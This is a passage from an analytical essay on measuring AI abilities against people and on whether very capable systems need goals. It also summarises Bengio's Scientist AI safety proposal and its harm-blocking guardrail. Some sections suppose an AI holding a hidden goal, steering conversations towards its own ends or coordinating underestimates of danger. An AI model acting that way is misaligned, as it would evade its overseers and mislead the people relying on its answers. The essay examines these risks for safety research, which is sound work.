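predicted score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

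The floor c is the score expected from guessing, such as 0.25 on a four-option exam. Suppose a person has a puzzle ability of 3 and a science ability of −1, while a model has a puzzle ability of −1 and a science ability of 3. The table gives their predicted scores on three imaginary benchmarks, each with a difficulty of zero and a floor of zero.

| Benchmark | Puzzle loading | Science loading | Person | Model |
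|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 1 | 0 | 95% | 27% |
| Science | 0 | 1 | 27% | 95% |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 73% |

The first two rows would be impossible with a single ability. The third depends on the formula's assumption that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. That is doubtful for some tasks, since an excellent chemist who can't read a diagram may be unable to start on a question about it. The lab also tried a formula that multiplies a separate curve for each ability, so that a test-taker needs all of them, but the fitting program didn't reach a stable solution. A compromise between the two formulas worked only under heavy constraints and predicted scores less well. The sum is therefore the most workable of the three, but this doesn't show that abilities really compensate for one another.

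The lab named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average humans and near skilled generalists, but below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, WMDP (hazardous biology and chemistry) | Above every human tier |
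| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index, GBAEval | Near skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old tests | Below people, but no leading model has taken the main tests |

Models lead people by a wide margin on some science benchmarks. People with doctorates in the field scored 43% on the WMDP chemistry questions, and the best model scored 81%. On GPQA Diamond, the figures were 81% and 95%. But the lab's results place every model since 2023 above the human tiers in science, and the 2023 models were not better scientists than professional researchers. As the lab acknowledges, these tests mostly reward recall across a whole field, whereas a working chemist knows one part of it very well.

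The lab compared the two versions by estimating how well each would predict scores left out of the fitting. It summed the logarithms of the probabilities that each version gave to those scores, so a higher total means better predictions. The total for the version with four abilities was about 1,000 higher than for the version with one, with a standard error of 33. Extra abilities that only fitted noise would not have improved these predictions. A version with three abilities achieved about four-fifths of the gain.

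This is strong evidence against a single scale for people and models together. It is weaker evidence against one for models alone, because the one-ability version in this comparison also had to fit the human results, including those on the eight benchmarks the lab had previously dropped.

### How secure are the human positions?

The lab had results for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-takers and benchmarks. The average test-taker had about six scores, from which the program had to estimate four abilities. Many combinations of abilities and loadings explained the scores equally well, and repeated runs produced two different sets of axes.

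The lab added two assumptions to get a single set. The first was a strict ordering of people, under which a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything, and a committee is at least as good as any of its members. The second was that each new model in a family improves on the last, though the data could override this. About nine-tenths of the gain in prediction from using four abilities remained without these assumptions.

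The human positions depend on them much more. The ordering builds dominance into the human tiers, so the program could never produce a result in which a generalist beats an expert at puzzles. The lab's list of human results also includes no domain expert who took ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT. Science graduates scored 98% on ARC-AGI, and the ordering requires experts to be rated at least as strong. That is a reasonable guess, given how human abilities correlate, but the experts' lead over AI in fluid intelligence is largely inferred from other people's scores.

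"Average human" is also loosely defined. Online workers averaged 77% on ARC-AGI, and ordinary test-takers averaged 60% on ARC-AGI-2. The near-perfect human scores on these puzzles come from graduates or from panels, where a puzzle counts as solved if at least two people solve it.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently from the other six, though they fit the scores equally well. In those four runs, the best models are still below average humans in fluid intelligence and are about to pass every human tier in agentic capabilities, where the human positions are based on a handful of measurements. The human positions in science hardly changed between runs, so the models' lead on science questions is fairly secure. It is still uncertain whether they have overtaken the average person at abstract puzzles.

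### Why models fail at easy things

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner traces the use of "jagged" for such uneven abilities to a study co-written by Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, and credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with popularising it.

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) reports a small experiment that shows one way uneven ability can arise. Bhatia trained a small language model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model then solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled puzzles it had never seen. But when Bhatia gave it a puzzle one move from completion, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed when the puzzle was already solved, and gave its first wrong moves a probability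 of more than 97%.

The cause was the training data, which almost certainly included no nearly finished puzzles, because only about one random puzzle in three million is within 20 moves of its solution. The model did better on puzzles that resembled its training examples, whereas people find a puzzle easier when it needs fewer moves. Adding nearly finished puzzles to the training data would probably correct the fault. Commercial models are trained on far more varied data, so they should have fewer such gaps, but those gaps may still be in tasks that a person would never think to check.

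In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) searched for such gaps in leading models. One of their 544 questions shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers started each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts.

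The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the models had to be right on repeated attempts and on all the variants in a group, the average fell to 85.8%. Given four attempts, these five solved every group at least once, so they seldom lacked the ability altogether. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the benchmark, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

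Random errors are enough to explain a drop of this size. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. The drop still matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, because even with a small error rate, the chance of a mistake grows over a long series of easy steps. However, the exam doesn't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that had tripped up a model and on which failure would look absurd. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, absurd-looking failures don't refute general intelligence.

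In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) takes artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. In April 2025, he used "Jagged AGI" for models that were superhuman in some areas but so unreliable in others that people often needed expertise to tell which were which (reproduced in Willison, 2025). By November 2026, he judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI. He thought simple errors were no longer the main issue and that the model's weaknesses had become harder to describe.

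In one test, Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable built a website covering the 35 major works on Auden's list, with annotations from Auden's own criticism. Mollick thought the work would have taken people months, and he found no major errors when he checked it. But the first version was joyless, though accurate, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also interpreted poems confidently without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but noticed none of them itself. Mollick wasn't sure whether the cause was the model, his instructions or a difference in taste.

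These are one user's impressions of a few projects. They are compatible with Kelly and colleagues' results, because Mollick mostly gave Fable writing, research and programming tasks, while most of the errors in the exam involved images. The failures of judgement he describes are a bigger problem for a common scale than miscounted mugs, because benchmarks whose questions each have a single correct answer would hardly detect them.

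### A ten-part profile and its average

Another way to compare AI with people is to start from a theory of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The researchers take ten broad areas of ability from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which developed partly from the hierarchy John Carroll drew up in 1993. Each area includes narrower abilities, which they measure by adapting tests that psychologists give to people.

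Each area is worth 10 points, and an AI that earns all 100 counts as AGI.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
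| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every area and higher in seven, so no choice of weights would put GPT-4 ahead. But GPT-5's distance from 100 depends on the weights. If knowledge, reading and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven areas shared the other 40%, GPT-5 would score 74. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to reward breadth, and that other weightings could be reasonable.

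The weight given to each area matters less for people, because their abilities tend to rise together. GPT-5 has full marks in two areas and none in a third, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult. Its total of 57 therefore doesn't mean it resembles a person who is 57% of the way to being well educated.

GPT-5's zero for memory storage means it couldn't retain what it learned from one conversation to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI with the same zero could score 90 overall and still be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, similarly objects that a system with no lasting memory could still earn 9 points for a 90% score on speed. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), a simple average implicitly assumes that strength in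 one ability can make up for weakness in another. The four-ability formula makes the same assumption within each benchmark.

Hendrycks and colleagues liken a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. That comparison fits badly with an average, which hides a missing ability. If the comparison is right, a better total might multiply the scores for each area together, as a geometric mean does. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero because of their memory, and the total would show none of the progress between them.

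Workarounds make the profile harder to interpret. A programmer can paste an entire codebase into a model's working memory, or connect the model to a search engine, so that it seems to remember more than it does. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality. They argue that holding everything in working memory is inefficient and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. The objection is less persuasive for shorter tasks, because a person who keeps good notes can do a job as well as one with a good memory. Whether a workaround counts depends on whether we want to measure what a system can do or how closely its abilities resemble ours.

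The definition is clearly about resemblance to people, and it has the same limits as human testing. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that their definition also excludes autonomous agency and doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

There is also no deep reason to treat the human level as the endpoint, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point". Musser quotes him in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, which treats level and generality as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On that view, 100 only marks where an AI matches one familiar kind of mind.

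### Will the unevenness disappear?

Someone who favours a single scale can reply that jaggedness is temporary. GPT-4 scored zero in four of the ten areas and GPT-5 in only one, and later models may fill the remaining gaps. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Downes, 2026) quotes Mollick wondering "a bit anxiously" how long the jagged phase will last.

Filling gaps in a model's abilities doesn't necessarily make its profile more even. The standard deviation across the ten areas, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their average, rose from 2.7 points for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5, because mathematics and reading improved more than memory did. The spread must shrink if totals approach 100, since no area can exceed 10 points. But that would happen even if the models were becoming very uneven above the human level, which this test doesn't measure.

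In science, the best models already score above every human tier, so the remaining question is whether the tests measure what scientists do. The old question-answering tests can't support a forecast because nobody has run the main ones on recent models. For fluid intelligence and agentic capabilities, the lab extended the pace of the previous 18 months. In the six runs that agreed, the best models reach the level of domain experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and that of top performers by mid-2028, and they surpass committees of experts in agentic capabilities by mid-2027.

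The lab saw no sign of a slowdown, so it is reasonable to expect the gap in abstract puzzles to keep narrowing. The dates are much less certain because they assume progress continues in a straight line, the other four runs shift them by months or years, and the lab's 95% ranges extend years further.

If the forecasts hold, models will be ahead of every human tier on these three abilities, and so will rank above people however the abilities are weighted. This would be true even if the models remained very uneven, just as a decathlete can beat a schoolchild at all ten events and still be much better at some than at others. It would not give a single ranking of the models themselves.

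A system that leads on every broad ability may also trail on some tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026) breaks visual perception into finer abilities, and on counting, the models' accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5% even as overall accuracy rose. GPT-6 Astra did worse at perceiving colours than Qwen-3.8-Max, a weaker model overall. Before the researchers added Astra's results, all eight models failed the same 461 of the 2,876 questions in all three runs. Models from different developers share these failures, so switching to another developer's model won't necessarily help a firm that needs things counted in photographs.

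## What is agency, and could a very capable system lack it?

We need to know what agents have that capable tools lack before we can say whether a system could beat people at every kind of intellectual task without having goals of its own. The agents we know best are people, who want things, work out how to get them, and act on their plans. Because one person normally does all three, it is easy to assume that a capable machine would too.

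People who say that a very capable system could lack goals may mean that such a system is conceivable, feasible or likely. It is conceivable if the idea contains no contradiction, feasible if engineers could build it, and likely if developers will choose to build their most capable systems that way and succeed. Showing that such a system is conceivable doesn't show that developers can or will build one.

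### The parts of an agent

We can divide agency into four parts. Goals are the outcomes an agent acts to bring about. Situational awareness is its understanding of the circumstances relevant to those goals. Planning capacity is the ability to choose actions that serve the goals in those circumstances, and implementation capacity is the means to carry out those actions, such as hands, money or access to a computer. For example, a woman might want a cup of tea, know that the kettle is in the kitchen, decide to go there, and be able to walk there.

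She supplies all four parts herself, but people often divide them up. For example, a company that wants to cut costs may hire a management consultant. The company supplies the goal, the consultant studies the business and draws up a plan, and the company's managers carry it out. The consultant need not care about the costs, and next month could draw up an equally good plan for a different company with a different goal.

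| Case | Goals | Situational awareness | Planning | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making tea | The woman | The woman | The woman | The woman |
| Hiring a consultant | The company | The consultant | The consultant | The company |
| Ordering a website | The client | Mostly the client | The web designer | The web designer |
| Carrying out a will | The person who died | The executor | The executor | The executor |

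Software already supplies some of these parts. A navigation app plans a route to wherever the driver chooses, and a language model can suggest a plan for almost any goal a user types in. Planning and situational awareness are forms of capability. Implementation capacity depends partly on equipment, since a brilliant planner locked out of every computer can still plan but may be unable to carry the plan out. Agentic disposition depends mainly on whether the system has goals of its own.

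The consultant is an imperfect model for a machine without goals, because consultants have goals of their own. They want to be paid, and one whose firm also sells software may recommend buying it. The example therefore shows only that a planner can work towards goals it doesn't share. A homeowner who works out how a burglar would get in is a better example, because she plans for a goal she only imagines. A machine that planned only for imagined goals is at least conceivable. But it may be hard to train a strong general planner without accidentally giving it a goal of its own, which could distort its plans as an interest in selling software can distort a consultant's advice.

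### What it takes to have a goal

Goals are the hardest of the four parts to detect, because we can describe almost any behaviour as maximising something. Even a stone could be said to maximise the time it spends lying still. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested treating a thing as an agent when we can predict it more easily by assuming it has beliefs and desires. That assumption helps us predict what a cat at a closed door will do, but it doesn't help with a thermostat, which we can predict just as easily from its wiring. The approach is less useful for an unfamiliar neural network, because we would need some idea of which desires to assume.

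A system can also serve a purpose without having that purpose. Ants build complex colonies because evolution gave them instincts that work, and no ant needs to understand the colony. A program that trades shares might make its owner very powerful without having any concept of power. Good results therefore don't show whether a system wants those results.

The table lists six specific traits that a strongly goal-directed system would have, with an example of what it is like to lack each one.

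| Trait | What it involves | An example without it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that one is part of the world and affects it | A physics model that represents everything except itself |
| Planning | Considering many courses of action, including long ones | A program that can only split a question into smaller questions |
| Consequentialism | Choosing plans by their outcomes | A clerk who follows the rules whatever happens |
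| Scale | Taking account of distant and long-term effects | A shopkeeper who thinks only about today's sales |
| Coherence | Putting all one's effort behind a single plan | A dieter who keeps buying cake |
| Flexibility | Changing the plan when circumstances change | An insect that repeats a routine after it has stopped working |

All six come in degrees. A pocket calculator has none of them, while a navigation app that sends drivers around a traffic jam is slightly consequentialist. Scale is especially important for judging how dangerous a capable agent would be. Hardly anyone orders ten coffees to make sure that at least one arrives, because people pursue such a goal only within ordinary limits. A very capable system might have goals with similar limits, so it could be an agent without pursuing its goals by every available means.

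### Agency as a profile

These lists suggest that agency is no easier to rank than intelligence. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, reach that conclusion in a working paper they updated in July 2026. Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and Peter Railton, a philosopher, describe an agent by seven capacities:

- representing its surroundings, its own state and the actions open to it
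- having goals and directing resources towards them
- assigning an expected value to each possible action
- choosing and starting an action
- planning a sequence of actions and monitoring its own progress
- learning when results differ from expectations
- doing all this without outside control.

A system's levels on the seven capacities make up its "agential profile". The larva of a sponge swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef, but it can't plan. A robotic vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and switches itself on when the floor gets dusty, but a person decided that it should clean. Chai and Railton count both as agents with low profiles. Neither obviously ranks above the other, just as neither A nor C dominated in the table of three tasks. A grain of sand isn't an agent, even if the current carries it along the same path as the larva.

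Chai and Railton nevertheless think that agency and intelligence are closely connected, because acting is a way of learning. An animal that acts on an expectation finds out whether the expectation was right. If it was wrong, the animal can correct its picture of the world and then solve more problems. They argue that intelligence and agency evolved together for this reason. Their example from AI is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers reported that it played better as they removed human guidance.

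This is a good account of how intelligence can arise, but it doesn't show that an intelligent system must itself be an agent. A person can learn from a book about other people's voyages, and language models learn from a vast record of what people have tried and discovered. Chai and Railton themselves say that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, doesn't usually count as an agent because it only makes predictions.

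A system that never acts cannot always tell whether one thing causes another. Suppose its records show that people who take a certain drug live longer. The drug may be helping them, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. A trial that assigns the drug at random could settle the matter. Somebody has to run the trial, but a human scientist could do that and give the system the results. So learning may require an agent, but the agent need not be the system that does most of the thinking.

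Chai and Railton observe that, for now, people mostly choose the final goals of AI agents, and the systems choose the steps. The passenger in a driverless car gives the destination, while the car decides when to brake. The car can have a great deal of agentic skill even though the passenger chose its goal. Chai and Railton also argue that fixed responses make an agent less adaptable, and that animals and people change even their final goals. This suggests that adaptable agents may need some freedom over their goals, but it doesn't show whether a system that only answers questions needs any.

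### Why this is not the orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from particular goals, not from agency. Under this thesis, an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligent agent might care only about making paperclips. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal.

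We can picture the thesis as a graph with intelligence along one axis and possible goals along the other. Bostrom claims that agents could occupy nearly any point on the graph. A capable system with no goals of its own wouldn't appear on it, so we can't infer from the thesis whether such a system could exist.

The orthogonality thesis and the claim that a very capable system could lack goals don't imply each other. If every sufficiently intelligent agent came to value kindness, the thesis would be false, but a brilliant predictor that valued nothing could still exist. If every very capable system inevitably acquired some goal, and that goal could be anything, the thesis would be true, but a very capable system without goals would be impossible.

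If every capable system has goals, its developers need to make sure those goals are the right ones. If a system can be capable without having goals, developers might get much of the benefit without solving that problem, although they would still have to worry about its users' goals.

Legg and Hutter's definition rules out this possibility because it makes intelligence a property of agents that seek reward. A machine that could predict the result of any action but made no effort to be rewarded would score very badly. Given two buttons, it might correctly print "the left button brings a reward" and never press it, even though a person who consulted it could score very well. The machine's low score follows from what Legg and Hutter chose to measure and is no evidence that such a machine couldn't exist. It would still be highly capable, and whether it also had goals would remain an open question.

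### The intelligence forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak compares intelligence to physical strength in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023). The strongwoman Olga Liashchuk can carry 300 kilograms for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak is much weaker, but when he drives a forklift, the two together are stronger than she is. If strength is measured by what gets lifted, it belongs to the whole system, and the forklift provides nearly all of it despite having no desire to move anything.

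Barak thinks that language models can become more intelligent without becoming agents. Most of the computing power used to train a GPT model, one of OpenAI's language models, goes into making it better at continuing a text. Since people can phrase a huge range of problems as texts to continue, the model can become an ever better problem-solver while its users supply the goals. People assume that agency always rises with intelligence because our ancestors became more able to choose their own goals as they became more intelligent.

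Barak grants that a GPT model can "play" an agent if prompted to, and that the driver of the forklift may itself be an AI, perhaps made by further training of the same model. He therefore doesn't dismiss the danger of highly intelligent artificial agents. He thinks a world in which many agents with competing goals draw on the same source of intelligence is more likely than one with a single dominant agent, but says it might not be safer.

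The comparison makes it easy to imagine a very capable system that lacks agency. The language models of 2023 gave only weak evidence that such a system is feasible. They could write essays and computer programs while showing few signs of pursuing anything between requests, but a system could try to steer every conversation towards an outcome of its own and still do nothing when nobody was talking to it.

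Barak's point about computing power is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a small amount of further training might direct a large amount of capability towards a goal, as a small rudder steers a large ship. If an agent played by a model can send real emails and spend real money, its actions have the same effects whether or not the model wants anything.

A forklift also differs from a planner in how much its user can see. The driver chooses where the load goes and can watch it get there. A manager who asks for a plan to reorganise a company leaves hundreds of smaller choices to the planner and may not understand them all. If the planner had a goal of its own, it would have many chances to pursue that goal through those choices. The forklift argument is therefore most convincing for tasks whose results the user can check.

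### Could a superintelligence stay narrow?

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, the philosopher Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg describe an agent as something that acts in ways it believes will bring about what it desires. A general agent can act in a diverse set of situations, so a dog is a fairly general agent, while a thermostat is an extremely specialised one. They argue that a machine with very specialised desires could be superintelligent with regard to those desires without being a general agent.

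They also argue that such a machine couldn't become a general agent on its own, because its desires can only be reinforced from within. Their main example is AlphaZero. However well it plays, its only desires concern positions on a board, so it has no starting point from which to develop a desire for money or electricity.

Their use of "superintelligent" is open to an objection. They quote Legg and Hutter as defining intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve "its goals", but Legg and Hutter wrote only "goals". If intelligence meant success at one's own goals, a stone that wanted to lie still would be a superintelligence. Requiring it to outperform humans wouldn't help, because a stone can lie still for longer than any person. Legg and Hutter's wording avoids this by requiring success at many different goals, so a system that can only play board games doesn't qualify.

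A more serious objection concerns where desires come from. Some arise through reasoning, as when a person who wants tea comes to want a kettle. But if all desires grew out of earlier ones, nothing could acquire its first desire. Training can also produce desires. A network with random connections has no desire to win at the computer game StarCraft, but after enough training it plays to win. Its developers changed it from outside, and training it in a richer environment could make it a more general agent even if it never wanted to become one. Evolution, which has no desires itself, similarly produced animals that have them.

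Jebari and Lundborg could reply that the network and its training algorithm already formed a general agent, because together they could adapt to many situations. But that uses the word "agent" very loosely, since the algorithm only adjusts connections according to a rule. Their argument is more convincing as a claim about a finished system. Nothing in AlphaZero's training would lead it to pursue political goals. It shows that a system can have superhuman skill in a narrow field without general agency, but it can't show that this is possible for a system with broad capabilities.

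A broad system might also lack agency, for a separate reason. If agency consists of several traits, training may have to favour those traits before they appear. Developers could then keep improving a model's ability to answer questions, perhaps until it could answer questions no human can, without making it much more of an agent. Human vision, similarly, is very sophisticated and serves our goals but has hardly any goals of its own.

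This argument gets some support from the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Science is hard for people and wanting things comes naturally, but machines might learn science more easily than they acquire desires. However, a model that learns by imitating human writing learns from people who do want things, and it may have to reproduce some of their goal-directed behaviour to predict what they will write. Open-ended training environments also tend to reward systems that plan ahead, though whether success at long tasks requires wanting something is a further question. These points make a broad question-answering system without goals plausible, but they don't show that developers will get one by default.

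### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and his colleagues set out the most detailed plan for a capable system without goals. They call the system Scientist AI. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. According to LawZero's *Research* page, agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. LawZero wants to pursue intelligence while limiting the other two.

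In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain the mechanism and make a formal case for its safety. They start from the difference between predicting agents and being one. A historian can explain why a general ordered an attack without wanting the general to win. Likewise, a system could predict lying, planning and power struggles without engaging in any of them.

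An ordinary language model learns to continue human writing, so it may learn to imitate human aims along with human knowledge. Scientist AI would first change the training data by converting each source into a record of who claimed what and when, a step Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. If a newspaper quotes a minister as saying that a bridge is safe, the record would state that the minister said so, and when. That the bridge is safe would be a separate statement, whose truth is unknown.

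A neural network called the Predictor then estimates how likely such statements are to be true. It aims for the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating prior beliefs on the evidence. Suppose the bridge has a 90% chance of being safe before anybody comments on it. If the minister would call a safe bridge safe 95% of the time, and an unsafe one safe 80% of the time, the statement changes the probability only slightly:

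0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.91

If an inspector would call an unsafe bridge safe only 10% of the time, the same words from the inspector would raise the probability that the bridge is safe to 99%. The Predictor should treat both statements as evidence to explain. It should have no reason to repeat a statement because it sounds authoritative or because the user would like to hear it.

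For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements. When the question is whether a bridge is safe, one such statement might be that its steel has corroded. If there is a 20% chance of corrosion, and the bridge has a 60% chance of being safe with corrosion and 97.5% without it, the overall probability that it is safe is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.975, or 90%. In mathematics, the intermediate statement could be a proof sketch, which may allow more confidence in a result than an immediate guess would.

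Most importantly, training should never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. For example, a system that forecasts bank failures might be rewarded whenever a published forecast comes true. If a forecast of failure frightens customers into withdrawing their money, the system could learn that alarming forecasts are self-fulfilling. Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed body of data, so its training would never reward it for causing a bank run. The 2025 proposal also suggested restricting the system to counterfactual questions, such as whether the bank would fail if nobody saw the forecast.

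Ordinary code would handle any actions and check answers before releasing them. It would divide the odds of harm if the system answers by the odds if it stays silent, and withhold the answer if the natural logarithm of that ratio exceeds a threshold. If answering raised the chance of harm from 1% to 5%, the odds would rise about 5.2-fold and the logarithm would be 1.65. A threshold of 1 would block that answer but allow one that raised the chance from 1% to 2%. It would also allow one that raised the chance from 50% to 70%, so dangerous situations would need a lower threshold.

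Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause the kind of harm they consider, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If a disaster required 50 particular mistakes, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of occurring, the chance of all 50 would be 1 in 10⁵⁰. However, a hidden goal could cause all 50 together. The case for safety therefore assumes that such Predictors are rare to begin with and that training doesn't favour them. Consequence invariance makes the second assumption more plausible by removing one obvious reason for training to favour them, but experiments will have to test whether this is enough.

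The proof also doesn't cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, or harm from honest mistakes. It measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the available evidence, so the system could miss a hazard that doesn't show up in its data. Contextualization is still a list of requirements without a complete algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That claim is stronger than the case so far supports, because the safety theorem doesn't address whether a Predictor would perform well enough in practice to be useful.

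People could easily make even a perfect Predictor part of an agent. A company could ask it how likely each of a thousand plans was to increase sales, and write a short program to carry out the best one. The program would supply the goal, the Predictor would supply most of the intelligence, and together they would pursue sales. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent this, and LawZero is itself researching agentic extensions. Scientist AI would therefore separate capability from goals within one component, but people could still recombine them.

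By late 2026, LawZero had published the theory but hadn't demonstrated a working product. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. The money will help pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026). Be Giant's enthusiastic November essay, *How to keep AI in check?*, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero intends Scientist AI to start as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's actions would cause harm and blocks the risky ones.

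The proposal is the strongest support so far for the idea that a broadly capable system without goals is conceivable, because it specifies how one might work. Its argument that such a system is feasible is serious but untested. It gives little reason to think that most advanced systems will be like this. Chai and Railton cite a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99% of 1,000 developers of AI for businesses were exploring or developing AI agents. These agents need not have goals of their own, but their developers clearly aren't trying to keep AI from acting.

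### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues for the reverse separation in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), concluding that "we have liberated agency from intelligence". He maintains that language models process the form of texts statistically and understand nothing of their content, yet act successfully and can improve their behaviour through reinforcement learning.

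Part of Floridi's evidence was that the models of the time made silly mistakes. For example, ChatGPT failed to answer "Laura" when he asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. Such examples are less convincing now that the best models outscore people with doctorates on science questions in their own fields. If intelligence means capability, it is no longer plausible that these systems have none. But Floridi means something closer to understanding, and he accepted from the start that statistical methods could produce results indistinguishable from ours, so high scores alone don't refute him.

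Floridi and Barak described the same generation of chatbots in opposite ways. Barak thought a chatbot had intelligence because it solved problems, but lacked agency because it had no goals of its own. Floridi thought it had agency because it acted and could learn to act better, but lacked intelligence because it understood nothing. They could still agree about everything the chatbot did. Both were describing a system with a lot of capability and little or no disposition to pursue ends of its own.

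In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier (2023) objects that these systems act only together with people. ChatGPT writes nothing without a prompt, and a person has to choose a good prompt and judge whether the result makes sense. She concludes that the user and the model form a "collaborative agent", a concept she takes from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, in which one partner supervises the other. Since the human partner understands the text, the agent as a whole has some intelligence.

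Van Lier also thinks Floridi uses the word "agent" too broadly. In 2004, Floridi and J. W. Sanders defined an agent as a system that initiates a change in its environment, and they accepted that an earthquake would qualify. Van Lier proposes reserving the word for things with some control over what they do, so that they follow recognisable patterns but can depart from them. She leaves open whether language models meet this standard, and asks whether they can choose not to respond. Randomness in how a model picks its words wouldn't be enough, since a die is also unpredictable and has no control over how it lands.

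The earthquake is a good objection to the 2004 definition but a weaker one to Floridi's later article. There he contrasts artificial agents with a sea wave, which makes a difference to the world but can't learn to make a better difference. An earthquake can't learn either, so it would no longer count as the same kind of agent as an artificial one.

The objection about collaboration loses force as people do less of the work. In Chai and Railton's example, a person asks an AI agent to buy a cinema ticket. The agent looks up showings, reads reviews, considers what the person has liked before and buys the ticket. The person has contributed only a wish and perhaps a few preferences, much as a client does when ordering a website, and we still consider the web designer an agent even though the idea came from the client. The AI agent depends on someone else for its goal, so the example isn't evidence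 that it has an agentic disposition. But when the user neither chooses nor checks the steps, the intelligence behind them can't be coming from the user.

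## Does success at long tasks require wanting something?

An AI agent can buy a cinema ticket in a few minutes, and little is likely to go wrong. A project that takes months will run into unforeseen problems, and the agent has to get past each one and keep pursuing the original aim. Some researchers think that any system able to do this reliably must want something. If they are right, developers can't keep improving agentic skill without also creating some agentic disposition.

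### Soares's argument

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put forward this view in November 2023 in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. He was answering people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much, and who asked when those who had expected AI agents would change their minds. The models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as running a large engineering project or writing a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. Soares thinks these are "more-or-less the same fact". His argument has six steps:

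1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody planned for. This is an empirical claim.
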